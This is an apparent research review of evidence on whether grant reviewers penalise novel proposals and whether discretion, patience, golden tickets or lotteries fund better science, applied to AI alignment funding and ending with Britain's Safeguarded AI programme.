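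Reviewers may be right to give novel proposals lower scores, since new ideas may fail more often than familiar ones. To show that the lower scores are unjustified, a study also needs evidence that the proposals deserved better. Even an undeserved low score may come from misunderstanding the idea rather than fearing ridicule for supporting it. A funder could address misunderstanding by finding better reviewers, but those reviewers might be just as afraid of ridicule.

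### Counting unusual pairs

Most measures of novelty assume that new knowledge combines old pieces in new ways. In medicine the pieces are often keywords, because librarians describe each paper with about a dozen terms from a fixed list. A paper with 12 terms contains 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs. If six of those pairs have never appeared in an earlier paper, about 9% of its pairs are new. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) hired a librarian to assign terms to grant proposals and measured the proposals' novelty this way in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*.

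Another method measures novelty using the journals a paper cites. Uzzi and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) describes it. The method compares how often each pair of journals appears together in reference lists with how often the pair would appear together by chance. Suppose a physics journal and a psychology journal would appear together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 20, but they appear together only 40 times. The pair's z-score is (40 − 100) ÷ 20 = −3, which makes it an unusual combination. A paper's median z-score shows how conventional it is, and its 10th-percentile z-score shows how novel it is, so a paper can be conventional in most of its references and novel in a few.

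These measures miss new ideas that don't produce new pairs. A mathematician who finds a new kind of proof may cite the usual journals and look conventional, and a concept too new to have a keyword can't form a pair at all. The measures can also make an applicant look novel for adding an irrelevant topic. Ke and colleagues counted only journal articles, leaving out conference papers and books. About 90% of the references in their data were to journal articles, so the omission matters little for science as a whole. It matters more for AI, because machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and alignment researchers also publish on web forums.

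Novel research isn't necessarily likely to fail, either. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of Marshall and Warren, who proposed that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused inflammation. An unusual pair of keywords is also a poor measure of the risk of embarrassment, since few newspapers would mock a new combination of an enzyme and a scanning technique.

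### A penalty for the most novel fifth

The most informative experiment took place at an American medical school that was seeking ideas about hormonal diseases. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which averaged about six pages. The researchers gave 2,130 scores in total, rating each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

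Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant evaluators. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, this is good evidence that expertise itself made people more critical. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's faults.

The experimenters couldn't assign novelty at random, because a proposal's novelty can't be changed without changing the proposal. Instead, they adjusted for the proposal's topic and length and for the applicant's publications and citations. They had this information for 689 of the scores, all for proposals from the school's own university. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with a margin of error of about 1.25 points. That is a large difference, but scores rose with novelty at first, and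 the most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of the fall.

This is fairly strong evidence that reviewers give very novel proposals lower scores, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that experts misread unfamiliar ideas because they judge them by what they know about familiar ones. They also tested whether evaluators were protecting their own work from competition. If so, evaluators should have reacted differently to novel proposals close to their own field, but the experimenters found no such pattern. They still couldn't rule out that very novel proposals produce worse results on average.

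### Criticism moves scores more than praise

Reviewers on many panels see each other's opinions, which could make a panel more cautious than its members would be individually. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), using two medical grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own.

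Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points more than evaluators who saw similar scores, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points more. One competition used a scale of 1 to 8 and the other a scale of 1 to 9. Evaluators who saw lower scores were also more likely to explain their decision by discussing the proposal itself, often pointing out further weaknesses.

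The difference between the effects of criticism and praise is less certain than these averages suggest, because an evaluator who had given a very high score could not be shown a higher one. Among the 430 scores in the middle of the scale, criticism lowered scores by 0.63 points and praise raised them by 0.56. When Lane and colleagues compared each evaluator's reactions to different proposals within this group, the figures were 0.91 and 0.51.

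If an enthusiast and a sceptic see each other's scores and react as these estimates predict, their average score falls by between 0.03 and 0.2 points. This small change could decide whether a proposal near the funding line gets funded. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) cites earlier research on a large set of panels in which discussion moved about one application in ten across such a line, more often down than up.

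Lane and colleagues didn't compare novel proposals with conventional ones, so their experiments don't show a penalty for novelty. Criticism would harm any proposal that divided its reviewers, but it might do most harm to proposals with obvious risks. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, *Peer review* (2022), reviewers read mock comments about proposals, and the risks in those comments predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did.

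### Applicants with unusual records

The European Commission set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support pioneering research with high risks and high potential gains. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) used ERC data to test whether the council chose people who did such research, measuring the novelty of each applicant's earlier publications. Applicants with more novel records were less likely to win grants, especially early in their careers. The penalty also appeared among applicants whose earlier work had been very successful, so weak track records can't easily explain it.

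*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the bias arose in the first stage, when panel members saw only a short description of the project and the applicant's CV. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim* reports that the panels took short cuts because they had so many proposals. Unusual ideas may therefore be marked down most in the first stage, when reviewers have the least time to understand them.

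An important weakness of the study is that it measured the novelty of applicants' earlier work, not of their proposals. A scientist with a novel record may submit a cautious proposal, perhaps because she expects reviewers to prefer it. The 2022 paper also used novelty as a stand-in for risk. The journal version has a new title, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), which describes the evidence more accurately. Veugelers had served on the ERC's Scientific Council for five years, so the criticism came from someone who knew the organisation well.

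Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin found a similar pattern in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021), which covers all the applications to a leading Swiss funding programme. Scientists with novel records were more likely to apply, but they received lower ratings and were less likely to get funding. Reluctance to apply therefore can't explain why so few of them won. Both this study and the European one provide evidence of a penalty for novelty, but neither shows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty is a mistake.

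### When American medical grants come up for renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied a larger set of decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They couldn't see rejected applications, so they checked whether the agency renewed existing grants, using 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015. It did so about 45% of the time. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant produced, and adjusted for many characteristics of the scientists, institutions and grants.

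| Measure | What counts as risky | How much less often the riskiest tenth got renewed than the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore the sources it built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Many keyword pairs are new to the scientist | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Many keyword pairs are absent from other funded work in the same area | 4.0 points |

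Scientists who pivoted faced about the same penalty whether or not they had told reviewers in advance. They could be less likely to get their grant renewed after moving into a new subject even if a panel had approved the move.

More novel grants, meaning those whose papers contained more new keyword pairs, had a better chance of renewal, and the benefit was about as large as the penalty for risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict the medical school experiment, because the two studies measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs that nobody had published before, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared within the previous three years, so a scientist who quickly joined a new trend could also score highly. Every grant in Azoulay and Greenblatt's sample had also already passed one review, which may have removed the strangest proposals. The renewal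 panels could read the papers that the scientists had already published, while the medical school's evaluators had only a short description of an idea.

Both results are consistent with reviewers liking novelty up to a point. A scientist may do better with work that looks fresh but still promises steady results than with an approach nobody recognises.

The NIH figures are correlations, and the researchers had to infer risk partly from how the work turned out. If a grant's papers vary widely in quality, the cause may be a bold plan or careless work. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) also point out that outside researchers can study only funded proposals. Azoulay (2023) has urged the NIH to use its own records to test whether the penalty exists when scientists first apply.

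### Does novel work pay?

Novelty seems to help most in small amounts. Uzzi and colleagues found that the papers most likely to become breakthroughs drew on mostly conventional combinations of sources, plus a few very unusual ones. Ke and colleagues found the same relationship in a different collection of almost 38 million papers. A proposal that combines a strange idea with familiar methods may therefore be more promising than one that is strange throughout.

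The benefits of novel research can take a long time to appear. Jian Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that novel papers were less likely than others to be highly cited in the short term but more likely in the long term. Novel papers also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A funder that judged its grants by citations after two or three years could wrongly conclude that the novel ones had failed.

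Novel work also seems to produce more varied results. In a 2001 study of patents, Fleming found that those with unfamiliar combinations of technologies were cited less on average, but their citation counts varied more. So a reviewer who expects the average novel project to disappoint could be right, even if the best novel projects are better than any conventional one.

The average result for novel work is more favourable among grants. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019) examined 170,000 grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science in the United States. It used software to compare each grant's summary with those of earlier grants. It estimated that going from a completely familiar grant to a completely novel one would raise a paper's citations from 29 to 76 at the NSF and from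 40 to 56 at the NIH. These figures compare the two ends of the scale, so the difference between two ordinary grants would be much smaller.

The estimates also come only from grants that reviewers approved. If reviewers demanded more of novel proposals, the ones they approved would be unusually good, and could outperform familiar grants even if the average novel proposal was no better than the average familiar one. Studies of published papers have a similar problem, since a novel project that fails completely may never produce a paper. The evidence shows that novel work can be very valuable, but not that a funder would do better by choosing novel proposals at random.

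### Why journals and funders may treat novelty differently

Funders judge research before anyone has done it, while journals judge it afterwards. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) examines how this difference affects what scientists choose to study. Suppose reviewers think an experiment has a 5% chance of overturning an accepted theory. If they see it as a proposal, they will think it will probably achieve nothing. But if the experiment does overturn the theory, the same reviewers will find the paper more interesting because the result surprised them. A funder has to pay for about 20 such experiments to get one success, while a journal can publish the success alone.

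Reviewers also have different information when they judge papers and grant proposals. Lane and colleagues note that the strengths of a finished paper are largely visible, so journal reviewers can concentrate on finding weaknesses. Nobody fully knows the strengths of a proposal yet. Scientists who keep looking mainly for weaknesses when they review grants may therefore undervalue what a project could achieve.

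Haining Wang notes that Teplitskiy and colleagues, in a 2022 study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers disagreed about as much over novel papers as over conventional ones. This counts against one explanation for conservative funding. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so they lose out when a funder averages the scores. But if novel work doesn't divide reviewers more than other work, averaging should not harm it more.

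The medical school's evaluators didn't disagree more over novel proposals either, but they gave the most novel ones lower scores. Reviewers can therefore mark down novel proposals without disagreeing more about them, if they broadly agree that the proposals are weak. Novel papers also tend to appear in less prestigious journals, which suggests that some editors or reviewers undervalue them, though authors may also choose to submit them there.

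Renewal decisions fall between the two kinds of review, because panels judge both past results and future plans. This may be one reason the NIH rewarded novelty at renewal. By then, a scientist with a new idea could show that it had produced results.

### When a low score is a mistake

Azoulay and Greenblatt made the most direct attempt to test whether the penalty is too large. They reasoned that reviewers should tolerate risk most when they know least about a project's potential value, as is often the case with new scientists and new subjects, because funding it would then teach them the most. They found instead that new scientists faced a larger penalty on most of their measures. In more novel areas, the penalty was larger for pivoting and standing out, but not clearly different for the other two measures. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a smaller penalty, although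 there were too few for precise estimates.

Their second test used later patents to compare the renewed grants. If reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants they renew should be better than the safe ones. Patents did cite papers from the riskier renewed grants more often. This held for all four measures at first, but reversed for extreme outcomes once the researchers adjusted for how productive the earlier grant had been.

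This second test is weaker than it looks. Suppose reviewers can predict exactly what each grant will be worth, and they renew every grant worth at least 5 units. Safe grants are worth either 4 or 6 units, and risky ones either 0 or 20. The renewed risky grants will be worth 20 units each and the renewed safe ones 6, a more than threefold difference, although both kinds faced the same standard. To show that reviewers demand more of risky work, researchers would need to compare the grants that only just passed.

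The scoring scale could also cause mistakes, even if reviewers judge the chances correctly. For example, one proposal might be certain to produce 5 units of value, while another has a 10% chance of producing 100 units and otherwise produces 1. The second is worth 10.9 units on average. But if the highest possible score is 10, a reviewer may count the 100-unit outcome as a 10, score the proposal 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and rank it well below the safe one, although it is worth more than twice as much. No study here measured how often this happens, but a funder that relies on a few very large successes should worry about it.

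Reviewers' scores are also a rough guide to quality in general. Haining Wang cites a systematic review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work. Kevin Boudreau is less critical in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, where he concluded from 52 published experiments that reviewers are better at rejecting unacceptable work than at ranking the good work that remains. If he is right, a funder should take seriously any basic error that reviewers find in a novel proposal, but shouldn't put much weight on a slightly lower score.

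### Could reviewers be afraid of ridicule?

None of these studies measured fear of ridicule. It is an unlikely explanation for the results of the two experiments, because the evaluators were anonymous and nobody could publicly link them to a proposal. The medical school's evaluators still gave very novel proposals low scores. They may have absorbed their profession's sense of what is respectable, but they weren't risking their own reputations.

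| Evidence | Is there a lower score? | Is it unjustified? | Does fear of ridicule explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Yes, for the most novel proposals | Possibly | Unlikely, because evaluators were anonymous |
| Lane and colleagues | Yes, after seeing criticism | Not tested | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| European and Swiss applicants | Yes, for people with novel records | Not tested | Not tested |
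| NIH renewals | Renewal is less likely for risky work but more likely for novel work | Some evidence for risky work | Not tested |

Fear could play a larger part in the decisions of public agencies. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that officials may feel pressure to show politicians a steady record of success. Officials under that pressure would fear failure, so a respectable project with poor odds would worry them as much as a ridiculous one.

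A better test would separate novelty from embarrassment. An experimenter could give reviewers the same proposal under either a plain title or one that invites jokes, and tell half of them that their names will be published. If the embarrassing title lowered scores only among reviewers who expected to be named, fear of embarrassment would be a much better explanation than doubts about quality. If it also lowered scores among anonymous reviewers, reviewers might sincerely think a ridiculous-sounding project is worse.

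### From medicine to alignment

Some of these findings probably apply to alignment research. If experts misread ideas far from what they know, there is no obvious reason this would happen only in medicine. The medical school experiment makes it more plausible that outside reviewers underrated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work, but it doesn't show that the work was good.

The problem of short first reviews seems especially relevant to alignment funding. The British Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, and a few dozen grantmakers handle most of the private money. If funders reject unfamiliar applications after a quick look, they may lose good ideas before an expert reads them carefully. Given the finding about close experts, a funder that sends each proposal to the person who knows the approach best will probably get a more discerning review but a lower score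 than a generalist would give, so it shouldn't compare the two scores directly.

The penalty for novelty is unlikely to be the same size in alignment as in medicine. Medicine has a large body of accepted knowledge, so reviewers can usually tell when a proposal departs from it. Alignment researchers still disagree about what the main problems are. Boudreau expects reviewers to share fewer standards in areas like this, so they may disagree about a strange proposal instead of all giving it a low score.

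Alignment funders also differ in who reviews proposals and how they decide. The NIH relies heavily on panel scores, while one or two supporters can be enough to get a grant funded at Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A penalty from group discussion should matter less to these funders, but one grantmaker's misunderstanding could matter more. Some alignment grantmakers may even be too fond of novelty. Buck Shlegeris thought that readers of LessWrong, a forum many people in the field read, were too credulous about ambitious new research directions.

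Even the evidence from machine learning doesn't settle the question. Haining Wang analysed 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine learning conference to compare ways of choosing among them, but he didn't measure their novelty. He also used citations to measure success, as did the studies of whether novel work succeeds. An alignment paper can attract many citations without making any AI system safer, and a result that matters greatly for future systems may attract few for years. A funder can check whether its reviewers give novel alignment proposals lower scores, but without a better measure of success, it will find it much harder to tell whether those scores are wrong.

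## Do personal discretion and tolerance of failure find better research?

A funder that doubts its reviewers' scores can let one well-informed person overrule them. It can also support researchers long enough that an early failure doesn't end their funding. American agencies and foundations have done both for decades, and economists have compared some of the results with those of ordinary peer review.

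### How DARPA chooses projects

The United States set up the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. DARPA hires scientists and engineers as program managers for a few years at a time and lets them decide which research to fund. They can ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*). Supporters of this approach often point to DARPA's early funding of work that led to the internet and the Global Positioning System, but a list of famous successes leaves out the projects that failed.

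Anyone proposing new work at DARPA has to answer a fixed list of questions that George Heilmeier drew up when he ran the agency in the 1970s. Applicants must say in plain language what the project is trying to do, then explain how people do it today, what is new in their approach and who would care if it worked. They must also describe the risks, the cost, the time needed and the tests that would show whether the work is on track. None of the questions is about how the project would look in a newspaper, though a careful applicant might mention this among the risks.

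The tests become milestones, and a project that misses them can lose its funding early. Congress copied much of this system when it created ARPA-E, a similar agency for energy research. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its program directors serve renewable three-year terms and have wide discretion over which projects to recommend, but they must also recommend ending projects that fall short. Goldstein and Kearney argue that people on short contracts have no career reason to build a record of safe choices. But such people will often have left before anyone knows whether their boldest choices worked.

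Coefficient Giving already gives its grantmakers similar freedom, but short terms would be harder to copy. Grantmakers are scarce, so replacing them every three years would be difficult, and in such a small field many of those who left would probably go to work with people they had funded.

### A missed milestone and a bad headline

Ending a project early is a good way to limit losses from technical failure. If a five-year project costs $1 million a year and misses its first-year milestone, the agency can stop it and save $4 million. Stopping the project doesn't undo bad publicity, because people will remember that the agency funded it.

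An agency can be very tolerant of failure and still have little protection against embarrassment. Looney wrote in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (2004) that some of DARPA's projects had failed because its mandate was to take risks, and that its low profile had mostly protected it from scare stories. But in 2003 DARPA cancelled a planned market for bets on Middle East events one day after announcing it, before anyone could find out whether it worked.

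Personal discretion may even make embarrassment worse. An official who follows a panel's ranking can tell critics that the experts chose the project, but a manager who overrules the panel leaves a written record of the experts' doubts that a hostile politician could quote. Goldstein and Kearney note that programs that pass over the highest-scoring proposals can face complaints about fairness and transparency.

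### When energy officials overruled the reviewers

Economists can study ARPA-E's choices more easily than DARPA's because ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal before a program director chooses. Goldstein and Kearney used its internal records on 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. A director first sets a technical target. One program sought electric-car batteries costing no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the typical cost was $800 to $1,200. About three experts then score each proposal on its likely impact, technical merit, team and management plan, and the applicants can reply to their comments. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

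To find out how often directors overruled the scores, Goldstein and Kearney compared the directors' choices with the proposals that had the highest average scores. If a program chose nine proposals, they counted any of them outside the top nine as "promoted". Directors had promoted 55% of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015. If directors had ignored the scores, they would have promoted about 69%, so they followed the reviewers to some extent.

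An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. But when two proposals had the same average, directors tended to prefer the one on which reviewers disagreed. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one with three 3s. Directors seemed to respond particularly to enthusiasm, since a high top score improved a proposal's chances even after accounting for its lowest score, and a low bottom score did no clear harm.

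The preference for disagreement is the less certain finding. It lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, while the preference for a high top score grew stronger. They also found that directors favoured proposals that reviewers had described as "creative", even over others with the same average score. But Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so one might have stood out by chance.

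Directors may also have had reasons that don't appear in the scores. In interviews, several said they ignored the numbers and read the comments. Some gave less weight to reviewers who were far from their own subject or known to be harsh. Directors also wanted a variety of approaches to the same target, so they might choose a doubtful proposal because it was the only one to try a particular method. A reviewer who reads only a handful of the proposals can't make that judgement.

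### Patents, papers and what they leave out

The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or a commercial step such as private investment. They made 15 comparisons, using different definitions of promotion and success, and found two differences. Projects that directors had promoted despite a low bottom score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to have any of the three results. At the loose threshold used for the second difference, chance alone would produce one or two such findings in 15 comparisons.

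Promoted projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it is too imprecise to rule out a lower chance of publication.

A larger problem is that nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have achieved. A fair test would compare the promoted proposals with the high-scoring ones that the directors turned down to make room for them. Goldstein and Kearney could compare promoted projects only with high-scoring ones that the directors had also chosen. The directors also managed the projects after choosing them, so good management could have made up for some poor choices.

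Publications and patents are also a poor measure of the agency's purpose, which is to transform the energy system over decades. A project that makes electric cars affordable counts the same as one that produces a single forgotten patent. Even waiting longer might not settle the question, because if each of the roughly 91 promoted projects had a 2% chance of a transforming success, there would be a 16% chance of seeing none. The study is good evidence that experts with discretion choose differently from a panel, and some evidence that their choices aren't reckless, but it doesn't show that they find more breakthroughs.

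### Patience for people at Howard Hughes

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't obtained strong data in time.

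Few scientists would gamble like this if one failure could close their laboratory. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether more patient funding leads to more such gambles. It studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that funds people instead of projects. Hughes usually appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction at any time and typically renews their appointments at least once. Those who lose their appointments receive two more years of support while they look for other money. NIH grants, by contrast, typically last three to five years and pay for a specified project.

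Hughes appears to tolerate early failure, as it says it does. A scientist's achievements made little difference to her chance of a first renewal but clearly affected her chance of a second. Hughes ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second.

Because Hughes appoints people who are already outstanding, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were too small to sustain a laboratory, so the winners still depended on other grants, especially from the NIH.

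They then used each scientist's sex, career stage, type of laboratory, funding and highly cited papers to estimate *p*, the probability that Hughes would have appointed that person. After dropping 49 people who had no good match in the other group, they weighted each remaining prize winner in proportion to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in talent or ambition.

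By this method, a Hughes appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. It increased the number among the most cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. The two groups produced similar work for about three years and diverged only after four or five.

The investigators also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that were cited less, relative to other papers of the same age, than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, but the investigators also wrote more papers of every kind, which weakens that inference. If total output rises by 39% and failures rise by 35%, the share of papers that fail hardly changes. This comparison is rough because the researchers estimated the two figures by different methods. The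 keywords on the investigators' papers also changed more than those on the prize winners' papers, which is more direct evidence that the investigators moved into new subjects.

The increase in top papers is harder to explain by volume alone, since it was more than twice the increase in output. But patience may not have caused it. Hughes investigators had larger budgets, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. They also received detailed advice from leading scientists and met every year to criticise each other's work. The selection committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. The study shows that the whole package probably helped, but not how much the tolerance of failure contributed.

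The evidence also applies mainly to researchers with excellent records. An alignment funder could use it to defend long, flexible grants to people like the founders of Resolution, but the study provides little evidence about unknown applicants with strange theories. Nobody was ridiculing the investigators' work on cells and genes, so the study also doesn't show whether Hughes would have been equally patient with research that embarrassed it.

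### When to stop a failing project

DARPA and Hughes both accept failure, but their methods conflict. DARPA's managers back projects that will probably fail and quickly stop those that miss a milestone. Hughes keeps supporting scientists whose first ideas fail. Azoulay and two colleagues drew on a theory by one of them, Manso, in which a funder encourages exploration by promising not to drop people after poor early results. A researcher who expects DARPA to end her project after a bad year has a reason to choose a safer one.

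Milestones are useful to the extent that early results predict later ones. Suppose a funder backs 10 projects, one of which would eventually succeed. Each costs 1 unit for the first year and 4 more to finish. Funding all 10 to the end costs 50 units for one success.

| What the funder does after the first year | Total cost | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues all 10 projects | 50 | 1 | 50 |
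| Stops five of the nine failures and keeps the good project | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Stops five of the nine failures, with a 50% chance of also stopping the good project | 28 | 0.5 | 56 |

Accurate milestones greatly reduce what a funder spends per success, but milestones that often stop good projects are worse than none. Engineers trying to build a cheaper battery can measure its cost each year. Milestones could also be useful for experiments on AI control, but less so for the most theoretical alignment research, where a funder may have to choose a person and wait.

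### Testing the golden ticket on rejected papers

A golden ticket is a more limited form of personal discretion, because the panel decides most cases and each reviewer can rescue one proposal. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given reviewers golden tickets since 2017 through its Villum Experiment programme. The US National Science Foundation proposed trials of them in its 2027 budget request. Wang found no study that compared projects rescued by golden tickets with those another rule would have chosen. The published research on Villum's scheme uses interviews and surveys about how grantees see risk.

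Reviewers would have many chances to use a ticket. In one set of Swiss grant applications, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line. It is unclear whether those reviewers knew something the others had missed.

Wang studied the scores of 10,625 rejected machine learning papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2017 and 2024. He left 2020 out of the main analysis because that year's scoring scale had only four values. He then compared different ways the conference could have chosen extra papers to accept each year, up to 10% of the number it had accepted.

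Suppose one rejected paper has scores of 8, 3 and 3, and another has 6, 6 and 5. A panel that ranks papers by average score will prefer the second, which averages 5.7 to the first's 4.7. A panel that looks for a lone supporter will prefer the first, because its top score is 5 points above the next one. Wang adjusted this gap for the paper's average score and number of reviewers, so that it measured only what the lone enthusiast added.

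He judged each rule by how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over the next two years. A paper's citation percentile is the percentage of that year's submissions that were cited less, so 50 is average. The table compares each rule with a lottery among all the rejected papers when the number of extra places is 10%.

| Rule for choosing extra papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
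|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher | 4.1 to 8.7 higher |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher | 3.6 to 8.5 higher |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 points higher | 0.3 lower to 4.3 higher |
| A lone enthusiast | 1.1 points lower | 3.6 lower to 1.0 higher |

Choosing papers by the panel's average score outperformed relying on a lone enthusiast by 7.75 points (interval about 4.4 to 11.1). Choosing by the highest single score also worked well, but mostly because papers with one high score tend to have high averages. That method's advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average.

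The lone-enthusiast rule and the lottery performed roughly equally. Wang treated two rules as equivalent if he could be fairly confident that they differed by less than 5 points. These two passed the test when the extra places came to 10%, but not at 5%, where the results were less precise. He chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which weakens the test slightly.

He also matched pairs of papers with the same average score, year and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had an individual score high enough for acceptance. Among the 698 pairs with citation records, the difference was 0.17 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. These results count against the idea that a lone high score usually contains information missing from the average.

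### Why a real ticket might do better

The lone enthusiasts in Wang's study didn't have to choose among the proposals they liked, but a reviewer with one golden ticket must decide which proposal to use it on. She may also know things that she can't express in a score. Wang couldn't tell which scores came from the same person, so he couldn't distinguish reviewers who were often enthusiastic from those who rarely were.

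Goldstein and Kearney's results suggest a similar difference. ARPA-E's directors favoured proposals with a champion, but they read the comments and knew the subject, so they could judge whether the champion had a good argument, which a formula that picks every divided proposal can't do. A funder that wants to use disagreement should probably treat it as a reason to reread the proposal, not to fund it automatically.

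The outcome measure is another weakness. Wang compared average citation percentiles, while supporters of golden tickets hope for a few extraordinary results. If a rule chooses 100 papers, moving one from the 50th percentile to the very top raises the average by only half a point, however important that paper is. The lone-enthusiast rule could find more breakthroughs than the panel average and still look worse on this measure, though nothing in the data shows that it finds more.

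Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. His main result held under several assumptions about these papers, but he couldn't rule out that they included the papers a lone supporter had been right about.

Conference papers also differ from grant proposals. Reviewers can see a paper's results, and researchers can improve a rejected paper and publish it elsewhere, while an applicant who doesn't get a grant may never do the work. ICLR's papers are closer to alignment research than medical grants are, but the conference seldom receives the kind of work that embarrasses funders.

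Before creating special votes, an alignment funder with some extra money could compare them with funding a few more projects from its existing ranking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could make this comparison with its own records, since its evaluators already fund projects that their colleagues dislike.

### Drawing lots

Reviewers' decisions already contain a good deal of luck, so funding research by lottery is less irresponsible than it may seem. Wang cites an Australian analysis that estimated how the same applications would have fared with different reviewers. It found that 59% of the 620 successful applications would sometimes have missed out on funding, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have succeeded every time.

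He also describes a natural experiment that began in 2009, when a stimulus law gave the NIH extra money. Its heart, lung and blood institute used the money to fund 165 grants that had scored too low for its usual budget. These grants produced about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 that had met the normal standard. A funder may therefore lose little by choosing at random among proposals near the funding cutoff, where scores are least informative.

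In one of its schemes, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has reviewers remove unsuitable applications, then chooses among the rest by ballot. Applicants favoured the idea by about two to one. The screening matters because a draw among all applicants would fund many bad projects. In Wang's test, the panel average did clearly better than a draw among all the rejected papers.

A lottery would give a strange proposal the same chance as a conventional one once both had passed the first review. It would help less with proposals that reviewers reject at that stage. It would also do little for a donor like Dustin Moskovitz, who wants to endorse what he pays for, and critics could blame him for including an embarrassing proposal in the draw.

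### A British bet on mathematical guarantees

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has used the ARPA model for a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an early description of the programme, presented quantitative safety guarantees as an approach that researchers had put very little effort into.

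The original plan was for researchers to write a mathematical model of something like an electricity grid and specify precisely which outcomes were acceptable. An AI system would then design a controller for the grid and supply a proof that the chance of a harmful outcome stayed below a set limit. A fairly simple program can check such a proof even when finding it is extremely hard. People could therefore use the design without trusting the AI that produced it, although they would still have to trust the mathematical model and the specification.

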